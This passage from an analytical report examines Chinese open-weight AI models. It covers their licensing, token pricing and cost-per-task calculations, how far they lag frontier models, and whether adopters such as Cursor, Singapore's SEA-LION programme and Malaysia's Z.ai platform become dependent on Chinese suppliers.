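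K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which gives Moonshot another way to earn money from open weights. Companies can still use K3 internally or build it into a product without one. Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller platforms. In August it was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters report cited by Sacra. If the large cloud companies accept, Moonshot will start earning money from customers who refuse to use a Chinese host. But they can also refuse and promote a rival's model that costs them nothing.

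Moonshot also releases its weights later than it used to. Four outside providers offered K2.6 on the day it came out. With K3, Moonshot waited ten days. It introduced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights about 12 days later (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Ten or 12 days without competition from other hosts can cover much of the period in which a model is most valuable. K2.6 held first place on OpenRouter for less than four weeks, and newer Chinese models soon overtook K3 on benchmarks.

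Chinese companies had been releasing models on looser terms until some became more restrictive in 2026. Alibaba limited some of its Qwen 2.5 models to research in 2024 but released Qwen3 in 2025 under terms that allow almost any use. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, released the weights of Ernie 4.5 that June. In 2026, Moonshot tightened its licence and Alibaba kept certain models closed. Chloe Fang, who founded a company that makes image and video models, told Ngai and Leung that Chinese firms use open source as "a global hook" and release better closed models later.

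Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, expects two pressures to make open release harder. Larger models cost more to train, so companies need more revenue, and more powerful models do more damage if misused. Moonshot has already had to consider misuse, and says it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A company can therefore keep publishing weights while removing some of the abilities that would make a model most valuable to a government or security firm.

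If Yang was right in 2024 that open release mainly suits companies that are behind, success gives them a reason to stop. Moonshot now has foreign customers, a well-known name and investors who expect it to reach $2 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. It needs the publicity from open releases much less than it did when users were leaving its app. Alibaba can remain open for longer because it can earn money from the servers, but it too has kept back some of its models.

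DeepSeek may be the exception. Graylin and colleagues report that it has no conventional business model, that it intends to keep releasing its weights, and that its valuation rests partly on the expectation of state support. That valuation is about 600 times its annualized revenue for the first seven months of 2026, while Moonshot's is roughly 50 times its annualized revenue for August. If private companies stop releasing their best models, Beijing could still pay DeepSeek to keep releasing its own, and open release would then become the state strategy that Demarais describes.

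## What makes the models cheap, and when a cheap model is good enough

Six months after releasing Kimi K2.6, Moonshot still charged its launch price for the model. Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.6 Pricing* lists $0.95 per million input tokens, $0.16 for cached input and $4.00 for output. Other hosts charged less. The comparison site Design for Online, which assessed K2.6 on 5 May, lists it at $0.75 for input and $3.50 for output. On 23 September, the lowest price among the model's 20 providers on OpenRouter was about $0.58 for input and $2.44 for output, both 39% below Moonshot's prices.

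### What goes into the price

A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token. DeepSeek V4 Flash needs about 26 billion, because it uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

Moving the weights from memory to the processor often takes longer than the arithmetic. K2.6's four-bit weights shorten this step because they are a quarter the size of weights in the common 16-bit format. Providers also process many customers' requests together, so the chips fetch each weight once for the whole batch. A busy provider can therefore sell tokens for less than a quiet one. Output costs more than input because the model writes one token at a time but can read a whole prompt at once.

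Customers who can wait make this sharing easier. Doubleword charges $0.18 per million output tokens for an immediate answer from V4 Flash and $0.09 for one within 24 hours. Moonshot similarly charges 60% of the normal Kimi K3 price for work that isn't urgent.

Computation explains only part of the price differences between models. In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, a fourteenth of Moonshot's price for K2.6, although V4 Flash needs about two-fifths as much arithmetic. V4 Flash also needs less memory, which accounts for some of the remaining difference, and the rest depends on how well each company runs its servers and how much profit it wants.

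Competition among providers reduces that profit. In July, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, the cheapest outside host sold V4 Flash for $0.18, while DeepSeek charged $0.28. An outside host doesn't have to recover the cost of training the model, so it can make money at a price that would lose the developer money.

DeepSeek then raised its prices. From 16 August, V4 Flash cost $1.32 per million output tokens at peak hours and half that at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines the peak as two weekday periods that match Chinese office hours. They cover only 35 hours a week and fall in the evening and at night in the United States, so most American firms would pay the lower price.

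The copies hosted by other companies stayed cheap. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026) recorded an OpenRouter price of $0.045 for input and $0.27 for output on 4 December. DeepSeek's off-peak prices for the same version in September were $0.22 and $0.66. V4 Flash was an older model by December, which may have encouraged hosts to discount it, but the developer of a closed model would not have had to compete with those hosts.

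These marketplace prices are also unstable. V4 Flash's input price on OpenRouter nearly tripled on 3 December and fell back the next day. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026) reports 47 price changes for the larger V4 Pro in 91 days. The tracker attributes the changes to DeepSeek, but the prices do not match DeepSeek's own list. More likely, OpenRouter changed which host's offer it displayed.

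Outside hosts' prices are a rough test of whether a developer is subsidizing its model. A host with no stake in the model's reputation has little reason to sell it at a loss for long, so its price is a rough upper limit on what the model costs to run. V4 Flash passes this test because outside hosts charge less for it than DeepSeek does, but V4 Pro fails. Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that DeepSeek decided in May to keep the model at a quarter of its original price, which made output $0.87 per million tokens. In December, other hosts were still charging about $1.51 for the April version. DeepSeek was either running V4 Pro much more efficiently than its competitors or selling it near or below cost.

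DeepSeek's supposedly permanent discount on V4 Pro ended after 12 weeks. In August, the company raised the model's output price to $3.96 at peak hours, above the original $3.48. It said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and halving the price outside Chinese office hours suggests that it was short of servers at busy times. It may also have been subsidizing the earlier discount.

Some Chinese companies no longer compete mainly on price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes laboratories that cut API prices by up to 99% within six months, while at least one decided that frontier capability justified frontier prices. According to *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (Blanco, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 for input and $10 for output in late October, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to *Model Pricing*, Moonshot AI closes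 the K2 models to new customers from 31 October and plans to retire them by the end of the year. After that, anyone who wants K2.6 at its old price will need another host.

### What a finished job costs

Sinolytics compared V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 89 times as much at $25. Few customers would save that much, because they also pay for input, the models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, and somebody has to deal with the failures.

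Suppose an attempt at a task uses u uncached input tokens, k cached input tokens and o output tokens, at prices pᵤ, pₖ and pₒ. Checking the result costs h, and a fraction s of attempts succeed. A developer then needs 1/s attempts on average to get one success, so a finished task costs

(pᵤu + pₖk + pₒo + h) / s

The coding job described earlier, with 50 calls and 2.95 million input tokens, shows how much each part matters. The closed model compared here is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. Codersera, a secondary source, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output.

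The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Both models use the same number of tokens, with 91% of the input cached, as in OpenCode's K2.6 sessions, and 60,000 output tokens, about 2% of the total.
- OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, as it did for GPT-5.4 mini.
- K2.6 succeeds 68% of the time and GPT-5.5 83%. These are roughly the scores of the best open model and GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working in a computer's command line, so they may flatter K2.6.
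- A developer who costs $60 an hour checks every attempt.

| | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input (265,500 tokens) | $0.25 | $1.33 |
| Cached input (2,684,500 tokens) | $0.43 | $1.34 |
| Output (60,000 tokens) | $0.24 | $1.80 |
| One attempt | $0.92 | $4.47 |
| One success, with free automatic checking | $1.36 | $5.39 |
| One success, with a 10-minute check per attempt | $16.06 | $17.43 |
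| One success, with a 30-minute check per attempt | $45.47 | $41.53 |

When software checks the results, K2.6 costs about a fifth as much as GPT-5.5 per attempt and a quarter as much per success. If a person spends ten minutes checking each attempt, the saving shrinks to 8%. The two models cost the same when a check takes about 15 minutes. Beyond that, GPT-5.5 is cheaper because the developer has fewer failed attempts to read.

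The formula favors the weaker model because it gives every attempt the same chance of success, even though a model that fails at a job once may fail in the same way again.

Caching affects cost almost as much as the choice of model. Without it, the K2.6 job would cost $3.04 per attempt. On OpenRouter in September, one provider charged $0.70 for input, less than Moonshot's $0.95, but $0.35 for cached input. The same job would have cost $1.34 there, 45% more than at Moonshot. At another provider, which charged $0.058 for cached input, it would have cost $0.51. A developer who picks a provider by its advertised input price can therefore pay more overall. A developer who switches providers mid-job also loses the old provider's cache.

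Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates the average cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks. The average reflects caching and how many tokens each model uses. It excludes human checking and counts failed tasks the same as successful ones, so each success costs more than the average suggests.

The table shows its results from June to early August 2026.

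| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July version | Open | 50 | about $0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | $0.04 |

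The Economist used nearly the same figures in July: $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, released at the end of that month, was even cheaper. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported that it was more than 100 times cheaper than Fable to run on the tests.

K2.6 no longer looked cheap compared with these models. Willison noted that it cost close to 30 cents per task, about ten times as much as V4 Flash, which scored higher. K2.6 also cost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed American model. Its price probably helps explain why developers left it so quickly.

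Both DeepSeek figures predate the August price rise. At the new prices, the cost of the example coding job on V4 Pro rises from about $0.18 to $0.35 off-peak and $0.71 at peak. If the index tasks use a similar mix of tokens, V4 Pro would now cost about 8 to 16 cents per task. Even 16 cents is a seventeenth of Fable's cost per task in July.

The cost of running a model depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token. According to Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens on the index than K2.6 (132 million against 166 million). But Moonshot charged $15 per million instead of $4, so the bill for output rose from about $660 to nearly $2,000. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that K3 also cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 on a separate test of long office tasks, despite its lower token price, and took nearly an hour per task.

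In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, counting only tasks that both solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI used DeepSeek's full price, before the discount. At a quarter of that price, DeepSeek would have been cheaper on all seven, but since August its peak prices have been back near the ones CAISI used. Much of the apparent cost advantage of Chinese models comes from comparing them with the most expensive American models when a smaller American one could do the same work.

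### Sending easy work to cheap models

A company can use several models, with routing software that sends each request to one that suits it. A simple router sorts requests in advance, for example sending invoices to a cheap model and security reviews to the best one. Another kind tries the cheap model first and passes the task to a stronger model if the result fails a check.

An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. At July's prices, sending 95% of tasks to DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04 and 5% to Claude Fable at $2.75 would cost an average of 18 cents a task, 94% less than sending them all to Fable. Fable would still account for 78% of the spending, and more if the hard tasks are also the longest. Even if this strategy fully succeeded, the frontier companies would keep most of the revenue from such a customer, though they would earn far less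 than when they had all the work.

The saving disappears if the cheap model fails too often. Let the cheap model cost a per task and the best model b, and let each check cost h. Suppose the cheap model fails at a rate e, every check catches the failure, and the best model then succeeds. Trying the cheap model first costs a + h + e(b + h), while going straight to the best costs b + h. The cheap model saves money as long as

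e < (b − a) / (b + h)

The table gives the highest failure rate at which it is still worth trying a cheaper model before Fable.

| Cost of each check | DeepSeek V4 Pro first | Kimi K3 first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 66% |
| $1 | 72% | 48% |
| $10 | 21% | 14% |
| $30 | 8% | 6% |

If a company can test answers automatically, it could try V4 Pro first even if the model failed nine times out of ten. Cheap models do well in programming partly because developers often have such tests already. But even a 10% failure rate is too high if a lawyer must spend half an hour reading each answer.

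Undetected errors need a separate calculation. If each one causes a loss of L, and the best model makes such errors at a rate e₀, the cheap model is worth using only when

e − e₀ < (b − a) / L

Using V4 Pro instead of Fable saves $2.71 a task. If each mistake costs $10 to fix, V4 Pro can make errors in 27 more tasks per 100 than Fable and still be cheaper overall. If each mistake costs $1,000, the limit is fewer than three more per 1,000. A cheap model that is good enough for drafting product descriptions may therefore be far too expensive for approving payments.

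### How far open-weight models lag

How many tasks a cheap model can take over depends on how far it lags behind the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. That standard is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

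K2.6 scored 151.6 on this scale, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5). By those scores it was five to eight months behind when it came out, though the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be smaller or larger.

Private tests usually show a larger gap. Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, sometimes with the test questions in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI found the same pattern when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model matched two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's own results, but in CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished, it matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

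Estimates for particular skills vary too. The newest figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, from October 2026, and about seven months on a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture, from September. After testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about equal overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

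A lag of four to eight months fits most of this evidence. With that lag, cheap models can do nearly everything the best models could do a year ago. Whether a cheap model is good enough depends on how recently the best models became able to do the customer's task.

### Whether good enough wins

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that cheap models are already good enough for most work. In its first report on open-source AI, it says the performance gap has narrowed to 3%. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less.

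Chinese companies make a similar pitch. At a conference in Singapore in June, Zixuan Li of Z.ai said the top American companies were selling Rolls-Royces and the top Chinese ones Mercedes. A salesperson at another Chinese firm told Tan and Li that offering 80% of the value at a much lower price was enough to win customers.

All of these people have something to sell or promote, so customers' behaviour is better evidence. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because the leading closed ones were too expensive. The Economist reports that OpenRouter's customers used the top American and Chinese laboratories' models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled. Since use of both grew, at least some of the Chinese models' gain came from new work.

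Mozilla also says that Microsoft and Uber are rethinking their reliance on closed AI tools as the bills add up, though that doesn't mean they are switching. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put them into finished products, against 63% for closed models. SlashData, the firm that ran the survey, attributes the difference to a lack of tools and support. If so, companies may have to spend part of what they save on tokens on engineers to make the cheap model work.

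Some customers choose Chinese models for reasons other than price. Aleksander Mordvinov, a Russian entrepreneur in Thailand, built his banking start-up on Qwen because he wanted to keep the company's data on machines he controlled. A closed model would not have suited him even if it had been cheaper and better.

By contrast, MetaComp, a financial technology company in Singapore, started building its AI system on Chinese open models but switched to Claude after Anthropic released Skills, a feature that lets users teach Claude a repeatable procedure. The company's co-founder, Bo Bai, told Tan and Li that his engineers "threw away everything" and started again.

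MetaComp left the Chinese models for a feature of the product around a model, and Bo's account doesn't suggest that the Chinese models had failed at a particular task. Mozilla's report found that changing the software around a model can affect performance more than changing the model. Chinese companies can copy such features, and outside developers can add them to open models, but a customer who needs one now may not wait.

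The gap is also wider than 3% on some tests. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, cites a result from the same Mozilla study in which the best open model failed almost twice as often as GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, scoring 67.9% to GPT-5.5's 83.4%.

Small differences in reliability add up over a long job. If an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row and succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it finishes about 61% of its jobs. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 95%. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller, but this effect helps explain why two models can seem equally good in chat and perform very differently as agents.

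Some tasks need the best model available. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes a test in which models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. That gap would matter to a company testing its own defences, though few customers have work like this.

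Frontier models also change what customers expect. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models have repeatedly caught up with a standard that closed ones had already passed. Meta's Llama 3.1 closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, after OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o that December. A programmer who might have been happy in 2023 with a model that completed a line of code might expect an agent to finish the whole feature by 2026. Even a cheap model that completed lines perfectly would then no longer be good enough.

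This applies only where people keep asking for more, and few people want more from software that reads invoices. Each advance at the frontier creates new work for expensive models, and a few months later cheap models can do the previous year's work. Which group gains more depends on whether customers keep finding valuable uses for the newest abilities, and so far they have.

American companies can sell cheap models too. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level of ability until July, when two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, undercut it in the same week. In September, Luna took first place on OpenRouter. If most customers want an adequate model at the lowest price, OpenAI can win them with a model like Luna, and Moonshot risks losing them if it charges as much for Kimi as its American competitors charge for their models.

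## Whether wide use makes companies and countries dependent

Whether Chinese models will be as hard to displace as Demarais predicts depends on how much each kind of user has built on them.

### Four levels of commitment

Users can commit to a model in four ways. One of them, fine-tuning, means training downloaded weights further on one's own material.

| What the user does | What switching requires | Who could cut the user off |
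|---|---|---|
| Calls a model through a marketplace | A new model name and a few tests | The marketplace or the provider, though other providers can take over |
| Builds a product on the model | New instructions, tests and tool settings | The provider, unless the company runs the model itself |
| Fine-tunes the weights | Repeating the training and testing on another base model | The host, or nobody if the user runs its own copy |
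| Adopts the cloud, chips and training courses sold with the model | New servers, software, contracts and skills | The cloud company, the chip supplier and the governments with power over them |

Companies that build products on one model can switch to another. MetaComp, the Singapore firm that moved from Chinese open models to Claude, discarded its earlier work to do so. Airbnb has made switching easier by never relying on one supplier. Its customer service agent uses 13 models, including Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*.

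Suppose that a better model would be worth g a month to a user and would keep its advantage for T months, and that moving to it would cost S. Moving pays only if

gT > S

Switching models costs a developer on OpenRouter almost nothing, so even a small or brief advantage is worth taking. This helps explain why the top-ranked model changes so often. But if switching costs a company $100,000 and the better model is worth an extra $10,000 a month, the advantage has to last more than ten months to justify the switch, and few leads in AI last that long. Fast progress can therefore make a heavily committed user more likely to stay, because its current supplier will probably catch up soon.

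### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users spotted references to Kimi in it and pressed the company to explain. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, the model before K2.6.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the company chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for its coding model. Cursor compared base models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of changing information and how efficiently they would run. It then trained Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code, and afterwards on simulated programming jobs, rewarding good solutions. On a benchmark drawn from its own engineers' work, the resulting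 model, Composer 2, scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4.

The American host Fireworks ran the model during training, on servers in the United States and Europe, and Moonshot was not involved in running it. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement with Fireworks an authorised commercial partnership. If Moonshot had ended the partnership, a legal dispute might have followed, but Cursor would still have had the weights.

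Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest went into its own training. The main burden of switching to a new base would be repeating most of that training. Cursor could reuse the practice tasks, the benchmark and the software. It had also tried part of its method on a small Qwen model, which suggests that little of the method was specific to Kimi.

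Cursor then decided to stop building its models on open-weight ones. It said a shortage of computing power had limited its training, and arranged to use a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which later bought Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, at a size comparable to Claude Opus and GPT, with ten to twenty times as much computing power as its earlier models.

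Cursor used Kimi to develop a strong product cheaply, but later stopped using it. Few other companies could do the same, because few have a buyer with one of the world's largest AI data centres. Most would have to move to another open-weight model, and the best of those are also Chinese.

### Singapore's national model

Demarais used Singapore as an example of a government choosing Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme has continued to build on models from several suppliers, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the choice as replacing one foreign supplier with another.

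The model is called SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages In One Network. Its developer is AI Singapore, a national programme launched by the government's National Research Foundation. SEA-LION is one of two national language models in a S$70 million programme, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*.

AI Singapore based the version released in November 2025 on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on text in 119 languages and dialects. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025), the model was then trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba also provided technical help, while AI Singapore prepared regional data and tested the results. Leslie Teo, who directs AI products at AI Singapore, said the aim was AI that was "open, affordable, and locally relevant".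 Anyone can download the finished model, which can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

AI Singapore had a good alternative. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes a version based on Google's Gemma 3 that also runs on such a laptop. This version ranked first for Tamil and Filipino on AI Singapore's regional benchmark, and fourth of 55 models overall. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that the programme has built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. Mark Pereira, the programme's head of partnerships, called this a "multi-architectural strategy" and said AI Singapore would expand it.

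AI Singapore's download page for *SEA-LION v4* lists versions built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. The main Qwen and Gemma versions each had about 1,300 recent downloads, very few for a model meant to serve a region of hundreds of millions of people. In May 2026 the programme released version 4.5, again built on both Qwen and Gemma, according to team member Montalan (2026).

If Alibaba stopped cooperating, AI Singapore could keep using every model it has already released. It would lose the help of Alibaba's engineers and perhaps access to the next Qwen model, but it already knows how to do the same work with Gemma. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend a similar approach in a July 2026 brief on products sold as "sovereign" AI, arguing that governments should manage their dependence on others rather than aim for complete self-sufficiency.

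### AfriqueQwen-14B

*AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adapted a Chinese model to 20 African languages. The project is not a clear case of Chinese influence in developing countries, because the developers worked mainly in Montreal. They came from McGill University, the Mila research institute, LMU Munich and Microsoft. Canadian public funds and Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, supported the research, and Microsoft contributed cloud credits.

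The researchers trained several base models in the same way, using about 26 billion tokens of African-language text, text in four widely spoken languages, code and mathematics. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate English material into 17 of the African languages. They then averaged each model's scores on seven tests, including mathematics, reading and translation.

| Base model | African languages, before | African languages, after | Change in English and French |
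|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 35.3 | 49.4 | −10.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 54.8 | 58.8 | −5.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B (Alibaba) | 33.5 | 59.1 | −1.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B (Alibaba) | 40.3 | 63.6 | −3.8% |

Qwen started well behind Gemma in African languages but ended ahead, and its English and French declined less. The researchers conclude that a base model's general ability matters more than its initial ability in the languages. This supports Demarais's view that Chinese models are attractive raw material.

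It also shows that a user would lose little by switching from Qwen to Gemma. The adapted Gemma 12B scored 4.8 points lower overall than AfriqueQwen-14B but slightly higher in translation. Google's larger Gemma 3 27B scored 60.7 without adaptation.

The computing cost of changing the base is low as well. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 14-billion-parameter model and 26 billion tokens need

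6 × 14 billion × 26 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ operations

An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the researchers' software used roughly a third of that capacity. At that rate, the job would take about 1,900 processor-hours and cost less than $6,000, assuming a rental price of $3 an hour. The true cost may be higher, because Qwen's tokenizer probably splits African-language text into more tokens than the Gemma tokenizer the researchers used for their count. The same calculation gives about $50,000 for training Singapore's 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

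Staff, data collection and testing cost much more, but most of the data and tests can be reused. A country is therefore only weakly locked in to a fine-tuned model of this size until officials and companies have built many services on it. AfriqueQwen is not at that stage. The researchers released it without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so it would need more work before a ministry or school could use it.

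### Z.ai's government contracts

Z.ai, or Zhipu, comes closer to what Demarais has in mind because it sells directly to governments. In 2025 its vice-president Carol Lin said it was pitching localised "sovereign" agents to governments around the world, according to DealStreetAsia's *Ahead of IPO, Zhipu AI partners Alibaba Cloud for overseas expansion*.

Malaysia is the most advanced case. Pandaily's *Zhipu Advances Malaysia's Sovereign AI Initiative* reports an announcement by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, that a national platform based on its open models had gone into operation. Z.ai adapted the models to Malay, English and Chinese, and intends the platform for government, businesses, researchers and schools. A national laboratory for training AI specialists opened alongside the platform. Z.ai promises that Malaysia will have full control, which is possible with open weights. But if officials,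 companies and students all learn on one supplier's platform, replacing it will take much more than retraining a model.

OpenAI has warned that Z.ai wants to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before Western rivals arrive, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*. OpenAI says Z.ai supplies governments and state-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, in some cases with hardware provided jointly with Huawei.

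OpenAI competes for the same contracts, and Z.ai's accounts show a much smaller business than OpenAI described. According to Z.ai's prospectus, as cited in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, installing models on customers' premises in Malaysia and Singapore brought in almost 18 million yuan (about $2.6 million) in the first nine months of 2025. The United States was the only other foreign market with such installations, and they brought in about $123,000. The prospectus confirms that Z.ai was helping to build national and municipal model platforms in Southeast Asia, but the contracts OpenAI described in the Gulf and Kenya had not led to any on-premises installations.

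In the first half of 2026, Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue from its API, and API customers can leave easily. Some of its foreign partners also sell competing models. The Australian company SCX.ai, for example, will host Z.ai's models alongside other open-weight and commercial ones, according to Telecompaper's *SCX.ai partners with Z.ai to host GLM models on Australian infrastructure*.

### The comparison with Huawei

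In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Fordham University law professor Chinmayi Sharma makes the fullest argument that free weights lead to lasting dependence. Sharma compares Chinese models to the telecom equipment that Huawei sold around the world.

Chinese state lenders gave Huawei's customers cheap credit, so poor countries could afford its equipment. Once a network depended on that equipment, replacing it became very expensive. In the United States, Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work was still unfinished. American officials had worried mostly about spying, but Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a state spied through a Huawei backdoor. In her view, China's power came from customers' dependence on it as a supplier.

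Ethiopia shows how a customer can lose its bargaining power. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion in credit for a national network and, unlike Western lenders, did not demand economic liberalisation. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition, and it had to split the next one between ZTE and Huawei to regain some leverage.

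Sharma thinks open weights now do what cheap credit did then. A model is useless without servers, chips, software and trained people, and Chinese companies supply all of these. Huawei launched a cloud region in Egypt along with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their processors the same day. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

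The comparison fails for the weights themselves, as Sharma acknowledges. A phone network needs spare parts and software updates from its manufacturer, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if its maker goes bankrupt or the maker's government forbids further exports. The Mail & Guardian's *The Global South's new AI architects* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion piece, makes this its main argument for Chinese models. It cites Sunflower, a Ugandan model based on Qwen that gives farmers advice in Luganda. A farmer could still get useful advice from it in five years, although a software company would find a model that old too outdated to use.

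Free weights also do not reliably lead to sales of Chinese products. Cursor trained its version of Kimi on Nvidia chips and ran it through Fireworks, and the makers of AfriqueQwen used Nvidia chips and Microsoft credits. Sharma herself observes that African sovereign AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. In these cases a free Chinese model created business for American companies, whereas Huawei made money from the equipment that spread.

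Sharma's better argument is that countries that want to keep up have to return to their supplier for newer weights. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on exporting them. But countries can choose among several suppliers, since Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete with one another, and Google, Nvidia and the Swiss developers of Apertus also publish weights. One company's decision to stop publishing would therefore do little harm, but an order from Beijing to every Chinese company would do more, because users would have to switch to non-Chinese open models, which are currently weaker.

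Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow" but would worry that it was deepening if Southeast Asian developers quietly stopped mixing American and Chinese base models. They had not done so two months after her article. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, a third-party directory, lists a fifth generation from November 2026 with versions based on Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron and Gemma. But the three largest models are all based on Qwen, and only the two small ones use Nemotron and Gemma. Singapore still has alternatives to Qwen, but may be getting less practice using them for its most demanding work.

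Sharma's comparison is strongest when a government buys the model, servers and training as a package, as Malaysia may be doing with Z.ai. Ethiopia's experience suggests such a government should bring in a second supplier before signing the first contract.

### Political censorship in the weights

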